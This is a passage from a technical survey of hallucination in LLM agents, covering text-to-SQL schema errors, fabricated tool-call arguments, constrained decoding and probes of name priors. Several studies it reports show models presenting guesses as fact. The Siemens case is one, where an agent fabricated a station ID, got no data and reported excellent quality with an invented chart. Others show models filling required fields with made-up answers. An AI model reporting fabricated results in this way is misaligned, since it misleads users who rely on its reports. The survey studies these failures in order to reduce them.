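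Once the names were supplied, most of the remaining failures were queries that ran but returned the wrong result. The second version of SAL produced 174 of these, and 13 queries that did not run. *SAL* classes all 174 as reasoning errors. It estimates that most grouped or totalled the data wrongly, 15 to 20% joined tables on the wrong columns, and a similar share dropped or reversed a condition. Some of the wrong joins could count as mapping errors by the replacement test, since changing the column might repair the query. Still, the model got about 95% of the simple and medium questions right and only 41% of the complex ones, which is consistent with the remaining difficulty being mostly in the logic.

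The results come from one small model and one database. The same team wrote the questions and the keyword lists that SAL uses to choose tables, and it acknowledges that this may have helped its system. This possible advantage matters less for the comparison between no schema and a handwritten one, which differ by nearly 300 correct answers.

### Errors that return in later steps

An agent's earlier queries normally stay in its context, including those with wrong table or column names. In *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) studied whether the same kinds of error recur as a query is built up.

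The researchers took 500 questions from a smaller version of the BIRD benchmark and split each reference query into simpler queries that could run on their own. For a question about which customers of one branch took out large loans, the first simpler query might find all the customers of that branch. GPT-4o-mini wrote a question for each query, which gave 1,384 pairs. Five models, the newest of them Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, then answered the questions with the schema in the prompt.

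The researchers called an error recurrent if its type appeared in an earlier step and again in the final query, and emergent if it appeared only in the final query. Errors involving names that the schema does not support were among the most common and tended to be recurrent. Needless clauses, such as an extra sort or grouping, were more likely to be emergent.

In another condition, the models could see their earlier questions and queries. Earlier errors became more likely to recur, and new ones became less likely. Average accuracy hardly changed, at 38.3% without the history and 37.6% with it. The models may have copied their own mistakes. Confusing names in some databases could also have caused repeated errors, whether or not the model saw its earlier work. The higher recurrence with the history somewhat favours copying, but Moore and colleagues make no causal claim.

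The study does not reliably measure how often models invent names, because its automatic rules put harmless or merely unidiomatic syntax, such as `table.*` for "all columns of this table", in the same category as a non-existent column. That category can therefore be common even if invented names are as rare as Shen and colleagues found. Still, an agent like Granite may copy failed guesses left in its context, which is a reason to clear them once the real schema is available. Moore and colleagues suggest testing selective history but did not test it.

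### Newer models with the schema in the prompt

The retail benchmark by Rumiantsau and Fokeev also shows what somewhat newer models get wrong when they have every table and column name. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a 25-table sample database for Contoso, a fictional retailer. Each model had one attempt per question, with no tools and no chance to react to an error. The document the researchers added to the prompt is a simple semantic layer, a curated set of business definitions.

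Models released in 2026 might be expected to do well on sample retail data, but with the schema alone none of the three got much more than half of the questions right:

| Model | Schema only | Schema and definitions | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

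The last two columns count the questions a model got right only with the document and those it got right only without it. The losses may mean that the document misled the models on a few questions, or that their answers vary between attempts.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev examined the questions that the document had fixed. The failed queries used real tables and real columns, and they ran. The errors were in what the models took the names to mean:

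- "Sales" without further detail meant online sales by this company's convention, which are in `FactOnlineSales`. The models used another sales table.
- `FactInventory` records the stock of each product in each shop once a day. The models added up all the days and got totals about a thousand times too large.
- A `PromotionKey` of 1 means "No Discount". The models counted it as a promotion.
- The data ends in 2009. The models measured "last quarter" from today's date and found nothing.

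A new employee could also make the "sales" error, since the convention appears nowhere in the schema. Still, a model that picks one of the tables without mentioning the choice presents a guess as a fact. The inventory error is closer to a reasoning mistake, because the table has a date column and a careful reader could work out that Monday's stock and Tuesday's stock are largely the same goods.

The authors' commercial interest could have biased the results, as could their use of Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models under test, as the grader. Neither obviously explains the types of error they found. They also mention an internal trial in which an agent that had to find equivalent definitions through tools did no better than a model with only the schema. They give no details, but the result would fit the KAMI traces, where agents often did not read information they had to fetch themselves.

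### Looking at the data before answering

Several recent systems make inspecting the data part of the method instead of leaving it to the model's initiative. *APEX-SQL* (2026) observes that company databases often have opaque column names whose meaning is clear only from the stored values, so a model that sees only the schema has to guess. Its agent forms a hypothesis about a column and then queries the database to test it. *PV-SQL* (2026) lets the model send up to five small exploratory queries before the final one. These can reveal, for example, that a column stores "California" as `CA`. Granite invented this kind of fact when it searched for `SW`.

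Training can also produce the habit. The agent in *DualSQL* (2026) was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives rewards for good results. It learned to inspect sample values when a date format or column name was unclear, and to check that two tables shared identifiers before joining them. Results from KAMI offer indirect support. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 92.2% on the whole benchmark, while the older DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture, scored 59.4%. Roig attributes the improvement to V3.1's additional training for agent work, but DeepSeek has not published enough about that training to show which part made the difference.

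A model may skip the schema lookup even when the system provides one. The agent in *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) most often lists the tables and reads their definitions before writing a query, but some models repeat or omit steps. Putting the schema in the prompt removes that risk for table and column names, but this makes the prompt longer.

A query can show that a column contains `CA` or that every `FactInventory` row belongs to a single day, but no query on the Contoso tables would show that the company means online sales when it says "sales". An agent has to find that definition in a document or ask someone who knows.

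## Invented argument names and values in tool calls

Agents rarely invent argument names in tool calls because they have normally seen the real names in the tool definition, whereas an agent that queries a database may not have seen the column names. Invented values are much more common, and they are harder to catch because many arguments accept any text or number.

### Three kinds of invented argument

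The shop's refund tool takes an order number, `order_ref`, and a `reason`, which must be `damaged`, `late` or `duplicate`. An agent could invent part of a call in three ways:

| The agent writes | What is wrong | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `"notify_customer": true` | The tool has no argument with this name | Yes, if the schema forbids extra names |
| `"reason": "broken"` | The value is not on the permitted list | Yes |
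| `"order_ref": 5040` | The value is a whole number, but no order has that number | No |

A format check compares the call with the tool's schema. JSON Schema allows extra names by default, so a developer has to forbid them with the line `"additionalProperties": false`. The shop's definition lacks that line, so the check would accept `notify_customer`.

A program has to look in the `orders` table to catch order 5040. The agent chose order 5002 after writing `rgn = 1` for "North", but because that order exists, the lookup would not stop its refund.

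A value can be well supported even if the user never stated it. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) lists the legitimate sources: an agent can copy a value from the text it sees, take it from an earlier tool result, use a default from the schema, reformat a value or infer one. In the refund example, the agent took 5004 from a query result and inferred `damaged` from "arrived broken".

### How often models invent names and values

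Tzanis and Klontzas (2026), in *System 1 agents*, tested nine open models on 2,126 requests involving 157 tools for medical imaging and biomedical research. Each model ran with and without extended reasoning, and the researchers examined the first call it made:

| Fault | Share of calls |
|---|---|
| A tool that does not exist | None |
| An argument name absent from the tool definition | None for six models, 1.3% to 3.6% for the other three |
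| A value that the schema rejects | 0% to 0.8% |
| A value with no apparent source | 5.5% to 19.7% |

The figures for unsupported values are low estimates, and the high estimates reach 27.8%. Most of these values were settings the user had not mentioned, such as file paths, options and model training parameters. Not all of them are fabricated mappings. An invented file path points to nothing, but an agent that picks a reasonable number of training rounds may just be making a choice the user left open.

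Other studies also find far more problems with argument values than with argument names. *Agent Seer* (2026) describes a system that generates test scenarios from tool specifications. Among the records with faulty arguments, the main fault was an inaccurate value in 223 and a wrong name in 11. In *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered the inputs of four older models in 15 ways, such as deleting argument descriptions or adding noise to the request. The models never invented names in more than 3.7% of cases. But when the researchers removed one value from the user's request, the models sent values that departed from the task in 42% to 59% of cases.

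Xiong and colleagues attribute invented names to the models rather than to poor inputs, because no alteration made the names much more common. The programmer Armin Ronacher reached a similar view in *Better Models* (2026), after investigating a fault in the coding agent Pi. Pi's edit tool takes a list of replacements, each with an `oldText` and a `newText`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added a third field, such as `requireUnique`, `matchCase` or `in_file`. Pi rejected these calls, although the replacement text was correct in every one that Ronacher inspected. Older Claude models did not make the mistake.

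Ronacher could not reproduce the fault with a fresh request to edit a file, but when Opus 4.8 continued one user's long session, about 20% of its calls failed. He suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models in Claude Code, its own coding agent, or something very like it. Claude Code's edit tool has an optional extra argument, and the program silently discards argument names it does not recognise, so a model trained there could invent names and its calls would still work. This would explain why the newer models are worse, but Anthropic has not published the training details that could confirm it.

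### The Siemens factory experiment

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the damage an invented value can do. Grama Chethan, of Siemens Digital Industries Software, was developing an agent that answers questions about a simulated factory. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model, and its analytics tools accepted any text as a station identifier.

Someone asked the agent to show "non-conformance trends for the bonding station", or trends in products that fail their specifications. The agent searched for a station called `BOND-1`, which did not exist. The bonding station was the fourth on a line of six, and its identifier was `S4`. The query returned no rows. The agent took this to mean there had been no failures and reported that quality at the bonding station was excellent. The station actually had the highest rate of reported non-conformances on the line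 that week.

The answer also looked expert. It cited excessive curing temperatures for the adhesive, mentioned an aerospace standard and included a chart of failure modes. Chethan does not explain how a chart of failures fits with the claim that there were none. Because the query had returned nothing, the agent presumably invented the chart's contents as well.

Chethan then ran an experiment to measure how often this happens:

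1. Six configurations of the simulator represented an aerospace plant, a drug factory, a car plant, an electronics plant, a food and drink plant and a warehouse. A file for each one, the plant model, listed its stations, products, failure codes and other details.
2. Chethan wrote one question for each of 12 tools in each configuration, which makes 72. The questions used ordinary terms such as "the bonding station".
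3. Qwen3-32B answered every question twice, at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model always choose its most probable next word.
4. In one condition, identifiers were free text. In the other, each was an enum whose values the program drew from the plant model, along with information about each value.

| | Free text | Enums from the plant model |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated identifiers | 31 (43%) | 0 |
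| Empty results | 27 (38%) | 0 |
| Correct results | 14 (19%) | 72 (100%) |

The model fabricated plausible identifiers, such as `TABLET-PRESS-1` in the drug factory and `PICK-ZONE-A` in the warehouse. The rate ranged from 33% to 50% across the six configurations, so no single industry accounts for the result.

The counts are inconsistent, though. The free-text column adds up to 72, as if each question had only one of the three outcomes. But according to the text, the 31 fabrications include the 27 empty results, and the other four caused SQL errors. That would leave 27 of the 72 questions with no reported outcome. The text also says that only 14 identifiers matched the database, which would mean that 58 (81%) did not, and that three of those 14 were the right value for the wrong configuration. Fabrication was clearly common, but the 43% figure may be too low.

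The experiment also used only one model, and Chethan warns against generalising the rate. The same person built the system, wrote the plant models and judged the answers.

### Could the model have known the identifier?

In the free-text condition, the model probably could not have worked out the code `S4` from "bonding station". The phrase does not contain the code, and general knowledge of factories would not supply it, since `S4` is the tablet press in the drug factory. Chethan does not mention a list of stations in the prompt or a tool for fetching one. The 12 tools report on things like downtime, quality and suppliers.

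`BOND-1` is still a fabricated mapping, because the agent treated a guess as an established fact, but the agent did not ignore any documentation that gave the right code. The experiment shows what Qwen3-32B does when it needs an identifier that nobody has given it. The model could have asked for one, but the results have no category for questions to the user, so it is unclear whether it ever did.

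The enums prevented the model from using a code outside the list, and the accompanying information explained what each code meant. With only the list `S1` to `S6`, the model could not have written `BOND-1`, but it would still have had to guess which station did the bonding. A wrong guess would have returned real data about another station, which is harder to notice than an empty result.

Chethan acknowledges that a plain enum would probably have removed most of the fabricated identifiers, but did not test one. The experiment also did not include a tool for looking up stations. It therefore shows that supplying the codes and their meanings works, but not how much of the benefit comes from restricting the argument to those codes.

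### Enums and strict mode

A model writes a call one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In strict mode, the provider's software blocks any token that would make the call violate the tool's schema. If the schema permits only `damaged`, `late` and `duplicate`, the model cannot write `broken`. Anthropic calls this technique grammar-constrained sampling. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* similarly promises that the model will not leave out a required field or produce a value outside an enum.

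Strict mode works well against invented names. In Ronacher's tests, it eliminated the extra arguments in Pi's edit tool. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting tool use* has an entry for cases where "Claude invents tool parameters", with two symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| An argument that is not in the schema | The model generates too much when strict mode is off | Turn on strict mode, if it supports the schema |
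| A value outside the enum | Strict mode is off, or the enum is too large | Shorten the enum or add examples of valid calls |

The entry does not cover a value like `BOND-1` in a free-text field. A call with that value satisfies its schema, so strict mode does not block it.

One of Anthropic's examples shows the limits of the guarantee. A user asks for flights to Tokyo departing on June 1, 2026. The schema requires a `destination`, which can be any text, and a `departure_date`, which must be a date. A call with the destination "Kyoto" and a date in 2025 would also satisfy the schema. Restricting the destination to a list of cities would rule out cities that do not exist, but it would not stop the model from choosing Kyoto.

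Accuracy tests confirm that a call can be valid in form but wrong in content. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that compares calls with reference answers. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and forcing them to follow the schema changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) covers five small models whose output was valid 79% to 93% of the time. Forcing them to follow the schema raised validity to 100% for all five. This could fix a number written as text, but it couldn't supply a call that the model had failed to make.

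In very small models, the restriction can introduce errors. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule meetings. Every call was valid both when the prompt merely asked for the right format and when the decoder enforced the schema, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% with the prompt alone to 48% with enforcement. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes.

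All 104 wrong calls under the enforced schema had a wrong duration, and in 102 of them that was the only error. Ray suggests that a small model has little capacity to spare for following a rigid format while solving a task. That may be right, but this looks more like a problem with one field than a general loss of ability. A monitoring system that counted only valid calls would have shown no difference between the two versions.

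### Whether required fields make models invent values

The flight tool also has an optional argument for the number of passengers. The user did not give a number, so the model can leave the argument out. If the developer had made it required, strict mode would have ensured that any call to the tool contained a number, even if the user had not given one. OpenAI's strict format allowed no optional fields when it launched in 2024, as Willison noted at the time.

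Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested directly whether such forms lead models to invent answers. Thirteen models received social media posts that showed the number of replies but not their text. They then had to describe the reaction, either in prose, in a form where every field could be marked as lacking evidence, or in a form with required fields and no such option. The models had no way of knowing what the replies said, so any specific answer was an invention. These are the shares of responses with invented answers:

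| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Required fields, no way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open models | 65% to 100% | 60% to 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 correctly reported in prose that it had no evidence, but it filled in the required fields anyway. Haiku left all 40 forms unfilled and wrote an explanation instead. Most of the open models nearly always invented an answer in prose too, so the form made little difference. The strong claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" therefore rests mainly on GPT-5.5's results. GPT-5.5 behaved the same way in a second test, which used untranscribed customer support calls.

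In the support calls, GPT-5.5 invented a value for the customer's mood, a required enum, in all 20 trials. It never invented a customer quote, because that field accepted any text and the model could write "no quote available". An enum that prevents values like `BOND-1` can also leave the model no way to report that information is missing.

The shop's refund tool has this problem. Its `reason` field is required, and none of the three permitted values means "unknown". If a staff member writes only "Please refund order 5001", the agent must either ask for the reason or make one up. Adding `not_stated` to the list would give it a truthful option. In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 and Opus usually took such an option, but the open models mostly ignored it. Five of the open models also ran with software that forced them to follow the schema. The schema allowed "insufficient evidence" as a value, but they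 still invented answers every time.

These were forms, not live tool calls. An agent with a tool can usually ask a question instead of calling it, so a required argument puts less pressure on the agent to invent a value. Developers can remove that option with a setting that forces the model to call a tool. Anthropic notes that the model gives no explanation and does no extended reasoning before a forced call. Its newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, reject the setting.

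Still, models often invent missing values even when they are free to ask for them. Tzanis and Klontzas included 174 requests that left out a required value, and in the worst case a model invented it 62.1% of the time. The test did not include missing optional values, so it cannot show whether models would invent those less often.

In July 2026, Anthropic warned developers that its small Haiku models "may infer missing parameters", whereas Opus "seeks clarification when needed". Anthropic had removed this warning from its page by November. Larger models do not always invent fewer values. In the biomedical test, Qwen3.8-27B without extended reasoning performed worst, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B invented slightly fewer missing values, at 56%.

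An enum of tool names can have a similar effect. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), such a list lowered one model's score for recognising that no tool fits from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though "None" was allowed. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) reports losses of up to 29.5 points in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. A one-line answer limit, imposed along with the list, caused part of the loss. In Korean, the limit lowered the smallest model's score by 20 points, and the list itself restored nearly all of them.

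### Checking the value before the call

As a second safeguard, Chethan's system looks up each identifier before a tool runs. If the agent asks for the performance of `BOND-1`, the program finds no such station in the plant model, blocks the call and returns an error listing `S1` to `S6`. The agent can then retry with `S4`. This check catches well-formed values that refer to nothing, and unlike an enum in the tool definition, it takes up space in the prompt only when a lookup fails.

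The error message needs to explain what each valid code means. If it only lists the codes, the model may guess again, and a second guess from the list will pass the check because every code on it is real. An entry such as "S4: Bonding" would remove the need to guess. Anthropic similarly recommends that tools return identifiers with a recognisable meaning instead of opaque internal ones.

Long lists are a problem for both methods. Chethan says models choose just as accurately from larger enums, but no plant in the experiment had more than 14 stations. Anthropic lists overly large enums as a cause of invalid values. A shop with a million orders cannot list them all in a tool definition or an error message. It can still check that an order exists, and it could return only likely matches, such as recent orders by the same customer.

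A program can catch a real but unsupported value, such as order 5002, only by checking where the value came from. Developers can use a second model as a judge for this, but *Judges Follow the Reference* found that such judges tend to accept a value that appears in their input and reject one that does not. They rejected many correct values that the agent had taken from a default, even when they were given the default. The judges were more accurate when the input stated the expected value and the reason for it.

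In Tzanis and Klontzas's system, ordinary code collects possible values from the request and the tool's schema, and a model can only choose among them, not write its own. If a required value is missing, the program asks the user for it. The six versions they tested made 10,888 calls without an invented value. This follows largely from the design, since the researchers counted every option given to the model as supported. The more informative result is that the best version handled 93.9% of the main test requests entirely correctly, compared with 91.3% for the best ordinary agent.

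The method can still produce a value that refers to nothing. For Chethan's free-text `station_id`, it could not write `BOND-1`, but it might send "bonding station", which appears in the request but matches no identifier in the database.

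## Why a guess survives documentation that contradicts it

The manual in the constructed shop gives 3 as the code for the North, but an agent might still write `rgn = 1`. It may never have opened the manual, or it may have read the line but failed to use it when writing the query. Or its prior, the answer it tends to give without documentation, may have influenced the query more than the manual did.

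| Route | Evidence for it | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never read the documentation | The record shows no lookup before the query | Put the documentation in the prompt, or tell the agent to look it up |
| The agent read a rule but did not apply it | The rule is in the agent's context, but the query leaves it out or gets it wrong | Supply the rule when the agent needs it, or apply it in code |
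| A prior won | The agent makes the same guess that it makes without documentation | Use names that the model expects, or increase the influence of the documentation |

Exposure means that the relevant documentation was in the agent's context before it acted. An override is a fabricated mapping that an agent makes after exposure to documentation that contradicts it. Researchers can rarely tell from one wrong query whether the agent lost track of the documented rule or followed a prior. To find out, they have to compare the same model's behavior with and without the documentation.

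### Calculating before reading the rules

Many DABstep tasks are about the fees merchants pay on card payments. A file lists about 1,000 fee rules, with a column for each condition, such as the type of merchant or whether the card is a credit card. Some cells contain NULL, the database marker for an empty cell. According to the manual, a rule with NULL in a column applies to every value of that column.

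This differs from the usual meaning of NULL in SQL, a missing or unknown value. The condition `is_credit = true` excludes every row where `is_credit` is NULL. An agent that writes ordinary SQL will therefore leave out rules that apply, and the query will still run.

In the benchmark's early 2025 tests, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 76.39% of the easy tasks right but only 14.55% of the hard ones. *DABstep* lists several common faults, including agents starting to calculate before they had read the parts of the manual that defined the terms, but gives no frequency for this one. Some KAMI agents made a similar mistake until the task included an instruction to read the schema first.

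The 2025 scores are out of date. *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?* (Ye, 2026) reports that the top system on the validated leaderboard scores 89.95% on the hard tasks. The database company MotherDuck reports that Gemini 3 Flash, given the company's prepared documentation, answered 418 of 419 held-out questions correctly. These systems depend on work done in advance. For example, the leading system's developers checked its helper functions against the benchmark's own answers. Other named entries use simpler methods and mostly score between 20% and 26%. According to Adyen's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the validated list no longer accepts entries because a second version of the benchmark is coming.

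### Reading a rule without applying it

An agent can read the whole manual and still miss a rule. *DABstep* includes a trace in which an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find the fee rules that applied to one shop on January 10, 2023. The agent loaded the manual in its second step and, five steps later, wrote code to compare the rules with the shop's payments.

The code correctly treated empty cells as matching everything but left out the conditions on the shop's monthly payment volume and monthly fraud rate, which the agent would have had to calculate first. The agent returned 32 rules, some of which did not apply. The benchmark's makers observed more generally that agents follow explicit formulas well but are more likely to fail when a rule is only implied or has to be combined with others.

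Ye ran an experiment to find out which part of a documentation system helps. Ye wrote a "data contract", a file that explains the tables, columns and fee rules and includes SQL expressions for them. An agent could look up one part of it at a time. In a hollow version of the contract, the same lookup tools returned a message that no documentation was available. Other agents had no lookup tools for documentation and received either the bare schema or the schema with the full manual in the prompt. These are the shares of hard tasks that each model got right:

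| What the agent had | GLM-5.3 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare schema | 13.9% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Hollow contract | 19.3% | 22.6% | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Manual in the prompt | 22.9% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Full contract | 55.1% | 56.6% | 68.4% | 77.4% |

The hollow contract added 0 to 15 points over the bare schema, and filling in its text added another 26 to 36. The documentation's content therefore mattered more than the tools and instructions that came with it.

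Some agents had the manual in their prompt from the start, so their mistakes can't be due to a failure to open it. Yet the manual made almost no difference to Claude Sonnet 5, which got 79 of the 332 hard tasks right with it and 76 without it.

One task asked for the average fee that a card scheme called NexPay would charge for a credit transaction of 50 euros. The correct answer, 0.352294, includes the rules where `is_credit` is NULL. The agent with the manual left those rules out and answered 0.353053. This was an override, because the manual states what NULL means. The agent with only the bare schema gave the same wrong answer, as you would expect if an ordinary SQL habit had prevailed over the manual. But the agent with the manual could also have lost track of one line in a prompt of about 24,000 characters. Single results are also unreliable, because 94 of 401 tasks changed between right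 and wrong when Ye did a near-repeat of one of the runs.

To look for a general pattern, Ye checked whether the submitted SQL expressed all six required elements of the fee rules in 97 tasks that need them. Agents with the manual in the prompt expressed all six in 3% to 9% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents with the contract did so in 39% (GLM) to 98% (GPT-5.6). Ye's explanation is that the contract returns a rule in response to a specific lookup, whereas the manual's rules are hard to find in a long prompt.

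The comparison somewhat favors the contract, though. The manual omits one of the six elements, that an empty list also means "every value", so an agent with only the manual had to notice it in the data. The contract also supplies SQL expressions that an agent can copy, while the manual describes the rules in prose. The contract's advantage therefore comes partly from clearer content, and Ye acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this from the effect of better delivery.

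An agent could look up a rule and still apply it incorrectly. With the full contract, GLM failed 33 tasks that it had got right with the bare schema or the manual, and it had looked up the documentation in 26 of them. Ye later found that a five-line database function containing the NULL rule answered two of the failed tasks exactly. Stronger models had less trouble applying what they looked up. On 176 tasks that the contract's own SQL can answer in full, GLM got 60.8% right and GPT-5.6 got 94.9%.

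### Giving the correct tool an unexpected name

Ye's experiment can't distinguish a rule that a model lost track of from one that a prior defeated. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested priors more directly. They took about 1,000 requests from two public collections and gave models a list of at most ten tools for each. The list always included one tool that could do the job. The researchers then changed its definition, or added other tools, to make six configurations. For a request for the euro–dollar exchange rate on January 1, 2022, these were:

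| Configuration | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | None | `currency_conversion.get_rate`, with `from_currency`, `to_currency` and `date` |
| C2 | New tool name | `fx_historical_lookup` |
| C3 | New description | "conversion rate" becomes "foreign exchange mid-market reference rate" |
| C4 | New argument names | `source_unit`, `target_unit` and `temporal_ref` |
| C5 | New tool name, description and argument names | All of the above |
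| C6 | Similar but unsuitable tools added | `currency_conversion.get_rate_forecast` |

The main measure is the share of requests for which a model chose the wrong tool, either one that was not on the list or an unsuitable one that was. For C4 and C5, the researchers also counted faulty arguments, so those figures are not directly comparable with the others. These are the shares of wrong tool choices in the remaining configurations:

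| Model | C1: original | C2: renamed | C3: new description | C6: similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

The four stronger models made far fewer mistakes with the original names, but renaming the correct tool multiplied their error rates by roughly four to five.

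In C2 only the tool's name changed, while the request and the description stayed the same, so the new name must have caused the additional errors. This doesn't prove that a prior was responsible, because the researchers chose names with no important words in common with the originals, and `fx_historical_lookup` is harder to recognise than `currency_conversion.get_rate`. Two other tools in that example kept the `currency_conversion` prefix, and the error rate counts wrongly choosing one of these real tools together with calling a tool that no longer exists.

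### Measuring the strength of a prior

To find out what models expect, Qi and colleagues removed the tool list and had six open models write tool calls anyway. They call this closed-book elicitation. Each model produced ten samples for each of 300 requests, and the researchers calculated two scores:

```text
S_sel(q) = max_t (1/K) Σ_j 1[t_j = t]
S_use(q) = (1/K) Σ_i Jaccard(P_i, P_mode)
```

*q* is the request, and *K* is the number of samples (ten). `S_sel` is the share of samples that call the most common tool. If seven of the ten samples call `get_weather`, `S_sel` is 0.7.

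`S_use` measures how consistently the model chooses argument names when it knows the tool's name but can't see its schema. `P_i` is the set of argument names in one sample, and `P_mode` is the most common set. Jaccard similarity is the number of names two sets share divided by the number of distinct names across both. For example, {`city`, `date`} and {`city`, `date`, `unit`} have a similarity of 2/3. The six models' average scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.78 for tools and from 0.57 to 0.71 for argument names, so their preferences were fairly stable.

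The researchers then put the definitions back in the prompt. In the aligned setting, the tool and its arguments had the names that the model preferred. In one conflict setting, an equivalent tool had a different name and a reworded description. In another, the tool kept its name but had different argument names or types. The researchers sorted the requests into five equal groups by the strength of the prior. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

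| Error | Aligned, all groups | Conflict, weakest priors | Conflict, strongest priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 4.8% to 6.2% | 18.3% | 79.0% |
| Argument name that does not exist | 3.2% to 4.0% | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Wrong value or other schema violation | 4.2% to 5.0% | 7.8% | 16.2% |

In all six models, error rates rose only when the definition conflicted with the model's prior, and they rose most where the prior was strongest. Requests with strong priors were not harder in general, since their error rates stayed low when the names matched the prior.

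The researchers introduced the conflict experimentally but did not change the strength of any prior, so the relationship with prior strength is a correlation. Requests with strong priors may differ in other ways, such as involving common tools whose usual names are so standard that any replacement looks strange.

The argument-name rates are much higher than in Tzanis and Klontzas's biomedical test, likely in part because Qi and colleagues deliberately chose names that the models did not expect. In the C4 configuration, faulty arguments rose from 12.4% to 26.8% of Llama's calls to the correct tool. Strict mode would block the invented names, but it can't stop a model from choosing the wrong tool.

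Wrong values were less strongly related to the prior. This is not surprising, because `S_use` measures preferences only for argument names. The experiment therefore does not show how often a prior overrides documentation when the guess is a value, as with `rgn = 1`.

### Detecting the conflict inside the model

Qi and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from the activations whether a tool definition matched the model's prior. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, the best probes were right 86% to 87% of the time for tool names and 77% to 79% for argument names. When the researchers removed the tool list from the input, accuracy fell to between 51% and 53%, so the probes could not have relied on the request alone.

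To test whether probes were simply detecting unfamiliar wording, the researchers replaced preferred names with ones that were just as different but still fitted the model's expectations, such as `retrieve_weather_data` for `fetch_weather_info`. Probes could tell these from the originals only 60% to 62% of the time, so unfamiliar wording explains some of the signal, but not most of it.

The probes also predicted mistakes. When the conflicting inputs were ranked by probe score, Llama chose the wrong tool for 19.6% of the lowest fifth and 81.2% of the highest fifth. This correlation doesn't establish that the signal causes the mistakes, because a probe can detect a signal that plays no part in the model's choice. The researchers acknowledge that ruling out other explanations would require changing the strength of a prior while keeping the tool definition the same, which is hard to do in a trained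 model.

### Remedies that failed after renaming

Qi and colleagues tested five earlier methods for reducing tool errors. Relign, PALADIN and Gorilla train the model further, while LinSteer and PRISMS adjust its activations as it runs. The researchers tuned all five on the original tool definitions.

With those definitions, the methods reduced the rate of wrong tool choices by 5.8 to 10.3 percentage points, but after the correct tool was renamed, they increased it by 2.0 to 8.5 points. Gorilla, for example, lowered Llama's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% with new ones. None of the five methods lowered the average error rate across the six configurations. The researchers call this pattern hallucination escape.

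Repeating the closed-book test showed that every method had strengthened the models' priors. The methods that strengthened them most also raised the average error rate most, with a correlation of 0.96 across only ten combinations of method and model.

An experiment with LinSteer gives more direct evidence. LinSteer works by adding a vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations. The researchers split the vector into a component associated with strong priors and a remainder, and then applied each separately to Llama 3.1 8B:

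| What they added | Change in errors with original names | Change in average over six configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Full vector | −7.6 points | +0.7 points |
| Component associated with strong priors | −2.8 points | +0.9 points |
| Remainder | −4.7 points | −0.5 points |

This is an intervention because only the vector changed. Removing the prior-related component kept most of the benefit with the original names and eliminated the overall harm. The result covers only one method and one small model, but it supports the idea that strengthening a prior causes errors when the names change.

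Training on altered names helped more. One such method, RoTTuning, lowered Llama's error rate after renaming from 50.4% to 35.3%. But it raised the error rate by 3.7 points when the description changed and by 5.1 points when similar tools were added. Its training had not included either change.

### Directing attention to the tool definitions

Qi and colleagues propose a remedy called EscapeGuard. It acts on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the input influences the next token. For each request, EscapeGuard does the following:

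1. A probe gives the input a conflict score, *P*, between 0 and 1.
2. If *P* is 0.6 or lower, the model runs as usual.
3. If *P* is higher, the program adds 1.8 × (*P* − 0.6) / 0.4 to the attention scores for the tools' names and descriptions.
4. Once the model has chosen a tool, the program can do the same for that tool's schema, using a separate probe.

A conflict score of 0.8 adds 0.9 to the attention scores for the tool definitions, which multiplies their weight by about 2.5 before the model rescales its attention weights to add up to one.

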